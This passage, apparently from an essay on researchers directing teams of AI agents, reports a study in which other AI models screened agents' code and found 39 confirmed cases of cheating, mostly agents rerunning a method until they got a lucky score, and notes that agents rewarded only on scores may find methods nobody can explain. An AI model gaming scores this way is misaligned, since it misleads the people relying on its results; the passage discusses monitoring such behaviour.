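There is much more work to check. Reading all 1,601 short papers at ten minutes each would take 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Yueh-Han and colleagues had other AI models check the code before each run and look for cheating afterwards. They confirmed cheating in 39 cases, mostly agents that kept rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. A lead who relies on such checks has to test the checkers too, for example by reading a random sample of the work they approved.

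Wen and colleagues say they can understand and check the agents' ideas in far less time than they would need to come up with those ideas themselves. They expect understanding and checking them to get harder if people keep rewarding agents only for better scores, because the agents may find methods that work but that nobody can explain.

Someone who directs only agents gets no practice at helping a person whose confidence has collapsed, or at letting a colleague make a decision the lead could make faster. Organizations short of supervisors need people who can do both. A junior researcher with a team of agents could start by sharing the agents with a newer colleague and letting that colleague choose the next experiment.
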